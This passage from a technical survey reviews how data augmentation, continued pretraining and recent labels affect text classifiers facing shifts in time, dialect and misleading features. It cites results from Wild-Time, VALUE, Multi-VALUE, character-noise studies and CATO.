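The Wild-Time benchmark tests models on data from later years than the data they were trained on. Two of its five datasets contain text. One has HuffPost news headlines in 11 categories, such as crime, travel and technology, and the other has titles of research papers on arXiv in 172 subject categories. Yao and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained model, on headlines from 2012–2015 and tested it on headlines from 2016–2018. For arXiv, they trained on titles from 2007–2016 and tested on titles from 2017–2022.

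Ordinary training reached 79.40% accuracy for headlines and 53.78% for titles on unseen texts from the training years. Accuracy fell to 70.42% and 45.94% on texts from the later years, leaving robustness gaps of 9.0 and 7.8 points. Other dividing years would probably give smaller gaps, because Yao and colleagues tried a range of them for each dataset and kept the one with the largest drop.

| Training | Later headlines | Later titles |
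|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.42% | 45.94% |
| Mixup | 71.18% | 45.12% |
| LISA | 69.99% | 47.82% |
| Incremental training | 69.59% | 50.31% |

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces LISA, a form of mixup that blends only selected pairs of training examples. Wild-Time uses a version that pairs examples with the same label, so the blend keeps that label while mixing features that may be unrelated to it. For text, LISA blends the model's internal representations, so it produces no readable sentences and adds no new words. The 13 methods compared in Wild-Time do not include synonym swaps or paraphrases.

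Mixup's gain of 0.8 points on headlines is smaller than the standard deviation between runs of ordinary training, which was 1.15 points. LISA helped on titles but not on headlines. Incremental training goes through the years in order, so the model's last updates come from the most recent texts. It added 4.4 points on titles, more than twice as much as LISA, but it too did slightly worse than ordinary training on headlines.

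A second experiment used 30% of the titles from each training year instead of 90%. Its results include each method's accuracy on the training years as well:

| Training | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.55% | 46.07% | 7.48 points |
| Mixup | 52.66% | 45.98% | 6.68 points |
| LISA | 49.17% | 47.66% | 1.51 points |
| Incremental training | 50.34% | 48.88% | 1.46 points |

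LISA almost closed the gap, but nearly three quarters of the change came from lower accuracy on the training years. That may be an acceptable price for a classifier that will only ever see newer text. (The same experiment on headlines probably failed, since every method scored below 17%, even on the training years.)

The benchmark provides little evidence about how augmentation performs when labels are scarce. The main experiment had about a million labelled titles, and each classifier trained for 6,000 steps of 64 titles, which covers less than 40% of them. A classifier that sees most titles at most once has little opportunity to memorise them, and generic augmentation helps mainly by preventing memorisation.

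### When labels become more or less common

Some of the performance loss over time comes from label shift, because some research fields grow and others shrink. Substituting words at the same rate in every text doesn't change the label proportions in the training data.

Choosing which examples to blend can accidentally change the proportion of each class in the training data. Suppose a training set has 900 old complaints, 10% of them about signals, and 100 recent ones, 40% of them about signals. Signal complaints make up 13% of the set. If a program pairs every complaint with one from the other period, 37% of the partners are about signals, because most partners are recent. Signal complaints then make up 25% of the originals and partners combined. This pairing alone moves the training proportions closer to the recent ones, even if the program doesn't blend the pairs.

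Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, separated the effect of blending examples from the effect of choosing which ones to pair, using the arXiv titles. They chose pairs by various rules, then either blended each pair or trained on both examples unblended. Much of the improvement on later titles remained without blending, and methods did better the closer they brought the label proportions to those of the test years. Pairing by label alone leaves the proportions unchanged, so a change in proportions cannot explain LISA's result in Wild-Time. Plain mixup clearly helped in these experiments but lowered accuracy on titles in Wild-Time, so its benefit seems to depend on details of training.

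Teney and colleagues also warn that the rebalancing worked because labels happened to become more evenly spread in the later years. When they swapped the training and test years in a dataset of school portraits, the methods that had helped became harmful.

### Changing the date of a tweet

A direct test of augmentation over time would compare a classifier trained on old texts with one trained on the same texts plus synonym swaps or paraphrases, using texts from later years to score both. A limited search found no such tests, and no studies that used a language model to update old training texts for a classifier.

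The nearest experiment changes the date of a text and leaves its words alone. Ninalga (2023), in *Keeping in Time*, describes an entry to LongEval, a shared task on whether sentiment classifiers keep their accuracy over time. The method works as follows:

1. Put the year in front of each tweet, as in "year: 2018 text: I really do enjoy being single".
2. Train a teacher classifier on the labelled tweets.
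3. Replace the year on each unlabelled tweet with a random one from 2013 to 2021, and let the teacher label the result.
4. Train a second classifier on the teacher's labels, and then on the original labelled tweets.

Unlike a synonym swap, giving the model the year allows the same words to have different labels in different years, so in principle it could represent a change of meaning. But the year had a tiny effect in Ninalga's example. The model's score for the tweet about being single was 0.503 with the year 2013, 0.510 with 2018 and 0.495 with 2023, where anything above 0.5 counts as positive. The label changes to negative in 2023, a year for which the model had no labelled tweets.

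The table gives macro-F1 on tweets from the training period and after a shorter and a longer gap.

| Training | Same period | Short gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled tweets only | 0.7266 | 0.6725 | 0.6595 |
| Teacher's labels, true years | 0.7213 | 0.6747 | 0.6916 |
| Teacher's labels, random years | 0.7278 | 0.6749 | 0.6648 |
| True years, then labelled tweets | 0.7355 | 0.6728 | 0.6728 |
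| Random years, then labelled tweets | 0.7210 | 0.6833 | 0.6719 |

In the full method, using random years instead of true years raised the score by one point after the short gap but did not raise it after the long one. Without the final training on labelled tweets, random years lowered the score by 2.7 points after the long gap. Ninalga concludes that the augmentation brings significant gains, but the table gives one score per method with no measure of variation, so the one-point gain could be due to chance. The best score after the long gap came from using the teacher's labels without augmentation.

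### Updating old texts

A builder could use a language model to update old training texts, though nobody seems to have tested this. The prompt would contain an old complaint, such as "A bike has been dumped across the pavement", and some recent unlabelled complaints as examples of current wording. The model might return "Someone's left an e-scooter across the pavement again", and the builder would keep the label "pavement obstruction". O'Brien and colleagues used in-context rewriting in the opposite direction, to make new texts resemble the training set.

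Such copies would shift the vocabulary toward newer usage, which ordinary synonym swaps do only by chance. They would still carry the old labels, whether or not those are correct. The method also needs recent texts, so it can only adapt a classifier to changes that have already begun.

Could a builder extend past trends to anticipate the next change? Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tried this with the parameters of models instead of with texts. They trained a model on one period after another and saved each version, θ. They then estimated a future version by continuing the latest change:

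θ_future = θ_now + α (θ_now − θ_before) / Δt

Here Δt is the time between the two versions and α sets the size of the step. Madaan and colleagues also tried averaging past versions and shrinking the latest one. Across several tasks, including the HuffPost headlines and arXiv titles, no method consistently did better than the latest model unchanged. On news summaries, even when they chose α using future data, the best value was often below one or negative. A negative value means stepping backwards, against the trend. These experiments extrapolated parameters rather than vocabulary, but they give little reason to expect that last year's changes in wording can predict next year's.

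### Continued pretraining on recent text

Builders can also train the classifier directly on recent unlabelled text. In continued pretraining, they train a model such as BERT further to fill in blanked-out words in recent text, then fine-tune it on the old labelled set. This could handle changes of meaning that substitution cannot. A model that has trained on recent headlines may represent "tablet" much like "laptop" when the rest of the headline is about screens. Fine-tuning on old labelled headlines about laptops would then help it label new headlines about tablets correctly.

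The measured benefit is small. *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification* (2021) compared continued pretraining on text from the right period with the same training on text from the right domain alone. Matching the period made BERT better at filling in blanks but brought no clear gain in classifying political comments from Reddit. The model had learned changes in wording due to news events rather than the changes that mattered for the labels.

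Su, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Temporal Generalization of Pre-trained Language Models with Lexical Semantic Change*, suspected that blanking out words at random gives too little practice on the words whose meaning has changed. To find those words, they ran sentences containing each candidate word through BERT and grouped the resulting vectors into kinds of use. They then compared the shares of each use in two periods, p and q, by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

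JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

H is the entropy, as in the rule for deciding which incoming texts to rewrite. The paper has a minus sign between the last two entropies, which must be a mistake. Suppose that "tablet" means a pill in 90% of old sentences and 30% of new ones, and a computer in the rest. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0.97 − (0.47 + 0.88)/2 ≈ 0.30. It would be 0 if nothing had changed and 1 if the two periods shared no meanings.

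BERT was much worse at predicting words with high divergence than randomly chosen words, so Su and colleagues masked the 500 most changed words first and picked the remaining words to mask at random. They fine-tuned BERT on scientific abstracts from 2007, 2011, 2015 or 2019 and tested it on abstracts from 2021. The table shows F1, averaged over the four training years.

| Text for continued pretraining | Random words blanked out | Changed words blanked out first |
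|---|---|---|
| From the same year as the labels | 84.54% | 85.58% |
| From 2021 | 84.38% | 86.29% |

When words were masked at random, continued pretraining on text from the test year worked no better than continued pretraining on older text. When masking prioritized words whose meanings had changed, text from the test year gave a 0.7-point advantage, and the full method scored 1.9 points higher than ordinary continued pretraining on text from 2021. On two sets of political texts, the gains were 1.1 and 1.7 points. These gains are about as large as those from augmentation on new topics, but the method addresses changes in word meaning.

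### Labelling recent text

Training on recent labelled texts can correct for all three effects of time, including a topic that has moved to another category. When Yao and colleagues trained DistilBERT on labelled texts from every year in Wild-Time, it reached 78.11% on the later headlines and 52.12% on the later titles. That closes more than three quarters of each gap, so the later texts can't have been much harder to classify. Yao and colleagues do not say whether they kept the test texts out of this training set. If the test texts were included, the scores are too high, although they are still below the accuracy on unseen texts from the training years.

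*Temporal Adaptation of BERT* supports the same conclusion, since fine-tuning on labels from the matching period improved classification, whereas unlabelled text from that period did not. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) measures the effect by varying the training period while keeping the test period fixed and the number of training texts about the same, so a harder test set or a larger training set cannot explain the difference.

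None of these experiments tested how much a few hundred recent labels would add. The Wild-Time result used roughly 22,000 labelled headlines from the later years. Mixing 500 recent headlines into the 35,558 old ones would probably change little, because they would make up only 1.4% of the training set. Training on the recent headlines last, as incremental training does, or giving them more weight would make better use of them.

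Another option, which needs no new human labels, is to let the old classifier label the recent texts and then train a new one on both sets. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) found that this helped consistently across tasks and test years, though adding machine-labelled text from more years brought no further improvement. Ninalga's best result after the long gap used the same idea. This method can teach the new classifier new words that appear in otherwise familiar texts, but where a meaning or a labelling rule has changed, the old classifier will still label texts according to the old one.

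*Building for Tomorrow* (2022) recommends testing classifiers on several periods wherever dated texts are available. This test is missing for augmentation, but a city with a few years of labelled complaints could run it by training on the earlier years and testing on the latest.

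## Gains across places and dialects

When a city buys a classifier from another country, the local language differs from the training data from the first day, and local speakers can describe how. This makes a shift in place a good case for targeted augmentation, which varies a misleading feature and leaves the useful ones alone. Measured gains range from slightly below zero to more than 30 points, and are largest where the new variety differs mainly in spelling.

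### What a change of place costs

In *Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise for Zero-Shot Transfer to Dialects*, Srivastava and Chiang (2023) fine-tuned pretrained models on a standard language and tested them on related varieties. The table shows their scores for ordinary training, averaged over five runs. In the intent task, the model decides what a request to a voice assistant is for, such as setting an alarm.

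| Task | Trained on | Score there | Tested on | Score there | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | German | 98.2 | Swiss German | 74.9 | 23.3 |
| Intent | German | 98.2 | South Tyrolean | 59.5 | 38.7 |
| Intent | Italian | 97.5 | Neapolitan | 79.9 | 17.6 |
| Sentiment | Tweets from Spain | 66.9 | Tweets from Mexico | 66.6 | 0.3 |
| Sentiment | Tweets from Spain | 66.9 | Tweets from Peru | 49.6 | 17.3 |
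| News topic | Romanian | 77.7 | Moldavian | 85.7 | −8.0 |

The intent figures isolate the effect of language best, because the test sets are translations of the same requests. In the other comparisons, the subject matter changes too. Moldavian news was easier to classify than the Romanian news the model had trained on. The Peruvian tweets may be hard for any classifier, and without one trained on Peruvian tweets, nobody can tell how much of the 17 points comes from the change of country.

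For *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) collected reviews and Reddit comments from Australia, Britain and India, had native speakers label them, and trained nine models on each variety of English. When tested on reviews from the same country as their training data, the models averaged F-scores of 0.94 for Australia, 0.86 for Britain and 0.64 for India. A model trained on British text that did badly on Indian reviews might therefore be losing little from the change of country, because models trained on Indian text also scored low on them.

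### Local words and local judgement

The loss is much larger for hate speech. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) trained the pretrained model XLM-T separately on several sets of labelled posts and tested each version on Nigerian tweets. The paper reports average precision, which is high when the model ranks hateful tweets above the rest. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of tweets that are hateful.

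| Training posts | Held-out posts from the same set | Nigerian tweets, half of them hateful | Random Nigerian tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (US) | 84.2% | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| HERDPhobia (Nigerian, hate against Fulani herdsmen only) | 62.0% | 68.9% | 3.3% |
| NaijaHate (Nigerian, general) | 79.0% | 84.5% | 22.5% |

On the half-hateful sample, the model trained on US posts did about as well as putting the tweets in random order. Other models trained on NaijaHate selected the tweets in that sample, so it is not a neutral test, but the three training sets rank in the same order on the random sample. Only 49 of the almost 30,000 random tweets (0.16%) were hateful, which makes the scores on that sample low and uncertain. The Nigerian model's score fell from 79.0% on the half-hateful sample to 22.5% on the random one, which shows how much a test set with many hateful posts can overstate performance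 in use.

Some of the US model's errors come from local word use. A Hausa phrase for "How are you" contains a word that is an antisemitic slur in the United States, and the model gave tweets containing the phrase very high scores for hate. A developer who knew the greeting could add it to harmless training posts and keep their "harmless" labels.

Local judgement is harder to supply. In Nigeria, "herdsmen" refers exclusively to Fulani herders, so an attack on herdsmen is an attack on an ethnic group, even though the word looks like the name of an occupation. If a program replaced "farmers" with "herdsmen" in an American post labelled "not hateful", the new sentence would be fluent, but the label could be wrong. Someone who knows the setting has to decide whether the label still applies. Tonneau and colleagues used four Nigerian annotators from four ethnic groups, who followed detailed written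 guidelines.

Unlabelled local text also helped. Tonneau and colleagues gave a model of the same design as XLM-T the same amount of further pretraining, but on Nigerian tweets instead of tweets from many countries. With the same labelled posts, it scored 33.1% on the random sample, compared with 22.5% for XLM-T.

### Rewriting grammar by rule

Linguists have catalogued many of the ways in which varieties of English differ, and a program can turn their descriptions into rules. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-VALUE*, wrote 189 rules covering 50 dialects. One rule produces the "give" passive of Colloquial Singapore English. For the invented sentence "My neighbour was scolded by the driver", the program does the following:

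1. Parse the sentence and check that it is passive and names who did the action.
2. Take the subject, "my neighbour".
3. Add the verb "give".
4. Add the person who did the action, "the driver".
5. Add the main verb in its base form, "scold".

The result is "My neighbour give the driver scold". The meaning is unchanged, so the label should still be correct. The program applies a rule 100% of the time if linguists rate its feature as pervasive in the dialect, 60% if the feature is neither pervasive nor rare, and 30% if it is rare.

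An earlier system covers African American English and, unlike Multi-VALUE, changes vocabulary as well as grammar. For Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *VALUE*, the grammar rules include dropping "are", which turns "We are better than before" into "We better than before". The vocabulary comes from word vectors computed from tweets. Starting from a seed list S of known pairs, with vectors x and y for the two words of each pair, the program averages the differences:

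c = (1/|S|) Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)

The vector c points from one dialect towards the other. The program then searched for other pairs of similar words whose difference points the same way, and found 2,460. The researchers removed the bad pairs by hand, leaving 1,988. The method is still global substitution, but it accepts only neighbours from the other dialect.

The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy in classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The last column gives its accuracy on rewritten sentences that speakers of the dialect had approved or replaced.

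| Training text | Standard English | Rewritten by program | Checked by speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 94.6% | 92.4% | 92.0% |
| Rewritten, grammar only | 94.0% | 92.3% | 92.1% |
| Rewritten, grammar and vocabulary | 94.0% | 93.0% | 92.8% |
| Standard plus fully rewritten | 94.8% | 93.9% | 93.2% |

Training on both standard and dialect text added 1.2 points on the speaker-checked sentences without lowering the score on standard English, so the robustness gap fell from 2.6 points to 1.6. The checked set has only 592 sentences, so the gain amounts to about seven sentences. The combined training set was also twice as large as the standard one, and no control repeated the standard reviews to match its size.

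Vocabulary seems to have mattered more than grammar. Training on text with only the grammar rewritten left accuracy on the checked sentences almost unchanged, while adding the dictionary raised it by 0.8 points over standard training. Two larger inference tasks showed the same pattern.

Multi-VALUE's rules leave out vocabulary because they cannot describe it systematically. Its main experiments are on question answering, where it produced larger gains but somewhat reduced performance on standard English. The table shows F1 scores for RoBERTa on questions in standard and Indian English.

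| Training questions | Standard | Indian, rewritten by program | Indian, checked by speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.8 | 76.1 | 77.7 |
| Rewritten into Indian English | 81.1 | 80.3 | 80.5 |
| Rewritten with features of all the dialects | 80.6 | 79.7 | 79.7 |

Rewriting training data into the matching dialect recovered 2.8 of the 4.1 points lost on checked Indian English questions, but lowered the score on standard English questions by 0.7 points. Mixing features from every dialect recovered less and lowered the standard English score more. A builder who knows which dialect the classifier will be used on should therefore rewrite the training data with that dialect's rules.

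### Synthetic dialect and real speakers

On questions that the program had rewritten, the gain for Indian English was 4.2 points instead of 2.8. When the same rules produce the training and test text, a model can score higher by learning patterns specific to those rules. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026), a study of Korean dialects, identifies the same kind of inflation. Multi-VALUE's largest gain, from 61.5 to 74.7 with BERT on Singapore English, comes from a test of this kind, with no speaker-checked version for comparison.

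Even the checked sets differ from what people write. In the film-review test, 404 of the 592 sentences are program output that speakers accepted, and the other 188 are standard sentences that speakers reworded. Acceptance is also a loose standard. For each of VALUE's grammar rules, at least two of three speakers accepted 91–98% of the results, but all three agreed on only 58–85%. In Multi-VALUE, speakers judged 66% of the Indian English rewrites correct.

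Srirag and colleagues object that a language variety includes spelling, vocabulary and cultural habits as well as syntax. Their Indian Reddit comments, for example, contain passages that mix English with other languages, which no rule for English grammar would produce. Real text can also show its origin less clearly than synthetic text. When they asked an Indian and a British annotator to say where 300 texts came from, the two agreed only modestly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

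Neither VALUE study compared dialect rules with ordinary augmentation by training a classifier on plain synonym swaps, so it is unknown how much of the gain depends on the dialect. The closest comparison is with paraphrasing. For VALUE, the researchers also trained a paraphrase model to turn standard English into African American English. Its output was much more varied, but it contained some made-up details and left out some important ones, so the researchers rejected the model without training a classifier on its output.

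### Dialect text from language models

A large language model can change vocabulary, spelling and grammar together. *EnDive* (2025) uses the simplest method, giving GPT-4o three example translations into a dialect and asking it to rewrite a text in the same way.

*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) found that language models' knowledge of dialects is unreliable. One model changed "eggplant" to "aubergine" for Australians, who say "eggplant", and models gave Philippine English British spellings although it follows American ones. Models also kept reverting to standard grammar when told not to, much as the paraphrases in earlier sections lost their slang. Guidelines written by a language model can also cause errors. One guideline illustrated a change of tense by turning "She visited the museum yesterday" into "She has visited the museum", which omits "yesterday", and a model that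 followed it learned to delete expressions of time.

To correct such errors, Oh and colleagues used native speakers, many of them linguists, at several stages:

1. Language models with web search propose differences in vocabulary and spelling, while the grammar features come from the same atlas that Multi-VALUE uses.
2. Native speakers rate how common each feature is, from 1 (absent) to 4 (pervasive). Changing "call" to "ring" got a 3 for British English, which gives it a 60% chance of use.
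3. A language model writes conversations in standard American English and applies the selected changes, taking the grammar rules one at a time.
4. Further checks look for changes that the model missed or got wrong.

The speakers agreed with the atlas on only 34% of the grammar features when rating how people write to a chatbot. Annotators found the new text more natural than that of earlier methods in 98.8% of comparisons, but the earlier text was a weak baseline. One earlier method had produced "Thou have any tips" as Irish English, which Irish annotators called archaic. The 98.8% figure therefore does not show that the new text matches what Irish people write.

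After fine-tuning on the generated conversations, Qwen3-8B identified the dialect of natural texts from the International Corpus of English with 58.3% accuracy, up from 38.9%, so it had learned cues that also exist outside the synthetic data. The experiment does not measure whether the model also became better at classifying complaints written in a dialect, which is a different task.

### Deliberate misspelling

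Character noise is a much cruder method that requires no knowledge of the dialect. Aepli and Sennrich (2021), in *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Transfer Between Closely Related Languages*, picked 10–15% of the words in a training text and deleted, replaced or inserted one letter in each, so "This is a short example" might become "This ius a short example". Srivastava and Chiang also swapped neighbouring letters and altered up to 100% of the words. The table compares ordinary training with their heaviest setting, which adds four noisy copies of each text with every word altered.

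| Task | Trained on → tested on | No noise | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | German → German | 98.2 | 99.0 |
| Intent | German → Swiss German | 74.9 | 95.3 |
| Intent | German → South Tyrolean | 59.5 | 90.5 |
| Intent | Italian → Neapolitan | 79.9 | 91.0 |
| News topic | Romanian → Moldavian | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Sentiment | Spain → four Latin American countries (average) | 60.8 | 59.4 |

The gains for German dialects are among the largest from any text augmentation under distribution shift, and scores on standard German did not fall. Longer training alone is unlikely to explain the gains, because adding one noisy copy of the training data, with a quarter of its words altered, also enlarged the training set but left the Swiss German score at 71.2, no better than without noise.

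The method works here because one or two words usually identify the intent, and the dialect spells them slightly differently. "Sunny" is "sonnig" in German and "sunnig" in Swiss German. BERT splits "sonnig" into "sonn" and "ig" but "sunnig" into "sun" and "nig", so changing one letter produces two unfamiliar pieces. Training with noise helps the model handle these different splits.

Adding misspellings to the training data does nothing when the dialect uses a different word. German requests use "Alarm" where Swiss German ones use "Wecker", and no misspelling of "Alarm" resembles "Wecker". A builder can check for this without labels. Srivastava and Chiang suggest measuring how many of the word pieces in the new texts also occur in the training set, and how long the missing ones are. Short missing pieces point to differences in spelling, while long ones are more likely to be new words.

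The same check helps explain the Spanish result. About 61–63% of the pieces in the Latin American tweets occurred in the training set, compared with 63% for unseen tweets from Spain, so the change of country introduced hardly any new spellings for noise to imitate. For Romanian and Moldavian news, the evidence conflicts. Aepli and Sennrich used a multilingual model and lighter noise, and gained 1.4 points in the direction shown in the table and 5.1 in the other. In contrast, all eight of Srivastava and Chiang's noise settings lowered the score.

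Noise can also imitate the way people spell. Nigerian Pidgin has no agreed spelling, and "because" may appear as "bikos", which is five letter edits away, so a program that changes one letter per word cannot produce it. *Modeling Orthographic Variation Improves NLP Performance for Nigerian Pidgin* (Lin, Scholman and colleagues, 2024) generates variants from common spelling patterns, such as "k" for "c", and compares their pronunciation with that of the original. The probability of choosing a variant is proportional to 1/d, where d is the distance between the two pronunciations. For "anything", the variants "anyting", "anitin" and "onytin" have distances of 0.15, 0.36 and 0.44. If these were the only candidates, the program would choose them 57%, 24% and 19% of the time.

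Adding these spelling variants together with real Pidgin text from other sources raised sentiment scores by 2.1 points. This figure doesn't separate the effect of the variants from that of the real text.

### Reaching "bakkie" and "robot"

The two South African words from the traffic complaints show how much the choice of method matters. No study has tested these words, so the entries below are inferences from how each method works.

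| Method | "Bakkie", a new word | "Robot", a new meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary synonym swaps | Only if the word vectors include it | Repeats the British meaning |
| Grammar rules | No | No |
| Character noise | No | No |
| Dialect dictionary | Yes, if it pairs "pickup" with "bakkie" | Yes, if it pairs "traffic light" with "robot" |
| Language model with a checked local word list | Yes | Yes, if the list includes this meaning |

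The dictionary can supply the South African use of "robot" because it starts from the meaning. Replacing "traffic light" with "robot" turns "The traffic light at the corner is dead" into a correct South African complaint, still labelled "signal fault", whereas replacing "robot" in a British complaint is a mistake. Suppose the British set has 200 "signal fault" complaints that mention a traffic light and five "pavement obstruction" complaints about delivery robots. After adding one rewritten copy of each of the 200, "robot" occurs 40 times as often with "signal fault" as with "pavement obstruction".

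The dictionary supplies the outside information that concept shift requires, but using it would make the classifier misread many British complaints about delivery robots. That is acceptable in Durban, but a classifier that serves both South Africa and Britain would need each text to be marked with its country.

### Languages with few resources

Many languages lack the tools for making altered copies of text. Marivate, Sefara and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating an approach for low resource language dataset creation, curation and classification*, worked with Setswana and Sepedi, two official languages of South Africa. They had no developed WordNet for synonyms, too little text to train a language model, and no readily available system for round-trip translation. That left word vectors, which were also built from a narrow range of text. JW300, a collection of magazines from a religious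 society, supplied 92% of the lines used for the Setswana vectors, while the Setswana Wikipedia supplied only 478 lines.

The labelled data were 219 Setswana and 491 Sepedi news headlines, sorted into categories such as crime, sport and traffic. The program made 20 altered copies of each training headline. For Sepedi, the researchers also tried a quality check that compared vectors of the whole headline before and after the swap and rejected the copy if they were not similar enough.

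Augmentation improved most of the classifiers, but the results appear only in charts, so the size of the gain is hard to state. The gain is also uncertain because, with five-fold cross-validation, each Setswana test fold has only about 44 headlines, and a single headline changes the fold's accuracy by 2.3 points. The Setswana classifiers mostly chose between "General News" and "Other". The training and test headlines came from the same radio station's Facebook page, so this was an in-distribution test, like Marivate and Sefara's earlier one.

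Swedish has more resources, including its own BERT and good word vectors, but it lacks a full public thesaurus. Mahamud and colleagues tested their methods on the opinion data described earlier and on judging whether sentences are grammatical. The table shows their F1 scores averaged over training sets of 10% to 60% of the data, with the scores for the full data listed separately.

| Task and training data | No augmentation | Swedish EDA | Word-vector swaps only | Nouns for nouns |
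|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality, 10–60% | 0.568 | 0.602 | 0.603 | 0.588 |
| Grammaticality, all | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Opinions, 10–60% | 0.618 | 0.593 | 0.622 | 0.645 |
| Opinions, all | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The best method for each task added about three points on the smaller training sets, and no method helped on the full ones. These gains are no larger than the noise in the experiment. Without augmentation, the score on opinions fell from 0.66 to 0.59 when the training set grew from 50% to 60% of the data, although more data should not lower the score. On the grammar task, the program altered only the incorrect sentences, which also raised their share of the training set from half to at least two thirds. The test data again came from the same source as the training data.

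Large language models can now also generate text for such languages, but the shortage of material affects the models too. In the comparison by Pecher and colleagues, machine-written examples fell further behind human-labelled ones in Welsh and Swahili than in English.

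## Augmentation aimed at a known misleading feature

A dialect dictionary changes one feature that the builder knows will differ between training and use. The same approach can work for any misleading feature the builder can name, such as a writer's personal style. In counterfactually augmented data, editors instead change only the words that determine the label, then give the new text the new label. Rewriting style has done well in the few tests that exist, while label-changing edits have a mixed record.

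### One patient, two doctors

Suppose a hospital sends most of its pneumonia patients to Dr Lee, who writes long, formal notes. A classifier trained there may learn to associate long, formal notes with pneumonia, which won't help in a hospital where Lee doesn't work. To break this link, Feder and colleagues estimate the note that each of the other doctors would have written about the same patient. Their error bound covers this kind of shift.

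Their method, CATO, first matches patients who have the same label and similar side information, such as medications and test results, so that it doesn't copy the illnesses a doctor usually treats along with the doctor's style. This works only if the side information captures everything that affects both the choice of doctor and the content of the note. If another doctor, Patel, tends to get frail patients and the side information doesn't include frailty, the program will treat signs of frailty as part of Patel's style.

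CATO can then produce the new version in two ways. One is to give a large language model the original note and some matched notes by Patel, and ask for a rewrite in their style. The other works on vectors and needs an earlier note about each patient:

1. Take patient A, whose last progress note and discharge summary are both by Lee.
2. Find a matched patient B, whose progress note is by Lee but whose discharge summary is by Patel.
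3. Subtract the vector of B's progress note from the vector of B's discharge summary.
4. Add the difference to the vector of A's progress note, and keep A's label.

Suppose, using invented two-number vectors, that B's notes go from (3, 1) to (3.5, 4), a difference of (0.5, 3). If A's progress note is at (2, 1), adding that difference gives (2.5, 4) as the estimate of A's discharge summary in Patel's style. The difference also includes whatever happened to B between the two notes, so the method assumes that A's stay went much the same way. Because the estimate is a vector, a doctor has no text to check.

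Rewritten text can and should be checked, as an example in the paper shows. Because privacy rules prevent publishing real notes, Feder and colleagues had GPT-4 invent a discharge summary and rewrite it in another doctor's style. The original describes a "58-year-old male with a past medical history of hypertension". The rewrite describes him as "a middle-aged man" and omits the hypertension. The label "pneumonia" is still correct, but a label for hypertension would no longer match the text.

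### Notes from other hospitals

Feder and colleagues trained PubMedBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on biomedical abstracts, to find medical conditions in notes from MIMIC-III, a database from one Boston hospital. They tested it on i2b2-2010, a collection of records from elsewhere. The vector version of CATO raised precision, the share of reported conditions that were correct, by more than 7 points. It raised recall, the share of actual conditions the model found, by more than 8 points. Reweighting and three other robust training methods also helped, but less.

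A second task was to find personal details left in notes after names, dates and other identifiers were removed. The table shows F1 averaged over five runs.

| Training | ID (MIMIC-III) | OOD (i2b2-2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 79.34 | 66.92 |
| Naive augmentation | 80.39 | 66.52 |
| Reweighting | 79.92 | 70.02 |
| CATO | 79.73 | 71.88 |

Naive augmentation means asking a language model for more examples without matching. It had the best ID score on this task, on finding conditions, and on recognising the sections of a note without their headings, so anyone choosing a method by ID score would have picked it for all three. On OOD notes it helped with conditions and sections, but less than every robust training method in the comparison.

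### Restaurant reviews

The restaurant experiment used short reviews from the booking site OpenTable. A logistic regression on word counts predicted whether the overall rating was at least 3 out of 5. The misleading feature was whether a review mentioned food. To create a shift, Feder and colleagues selected reviews so that mentioning food correlated with the label at 0.72. GPT-4 wrote all the added reviews.

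| Training | Reviews added | Accuracy without shift | Accuracy with shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | None | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Naive: rewritten in the style of a random review | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Reweighting | None | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Rewritten in the style of a review with matching ratings | 926 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| CATO: matching ratings, opposite food mention | 2,537 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

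CATO recovered about half of the 21 points lost to the shift, and scored one point lower when there was no shift. It also added more than twice as many reviews as the other methods. No control added the same number, so CATO's 5-point lead over matching on ratings alone may not be entirely due to the changed food mentions.

The naive version probably did badly because of wrong labels. The example prompt in the paper tells GPT-4 to give the rewritten review the same score as the review it imitates. This is harmless when the two ratings match, but with a random pair it can turn a five-star review into a one-star review, which makes the old label wrong. The paper doesn't say whether the naive version used exactly this prompt or whether the new reviews got new labels. But wrong labels would explain why accuracy fell by 5 points even without shift. The further 2-point loss under shift amounts to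 at most 15 test reviews and could be chance.

On the clinical notes, the language model wrote additional examples and did not make each note more like a random one, so fewer labels may have become wrong. The added wording could help a classifier label another hospital's notes even if the link between style and condition remained. Feder and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two experiments used very different classifiers.

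### Edits that change the label

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews with as few changes as possible. To make one negative review positive, a worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in the phrase "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8.

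Words that nobody edits end up equally common under both labels. Suppose "horror" occurs in 30 negative reviews and 10 positive ones. If workers write a version of each review with the opposite sentiment and leave "horror" in place, the originals and the new versions together contain it in 40 negative and 40 positive reviews, and it no longer counts as evidence for either label in a naive Bayes classifier. The workers only need to know what makes a review positive or negative, not that "horror" is misleading.

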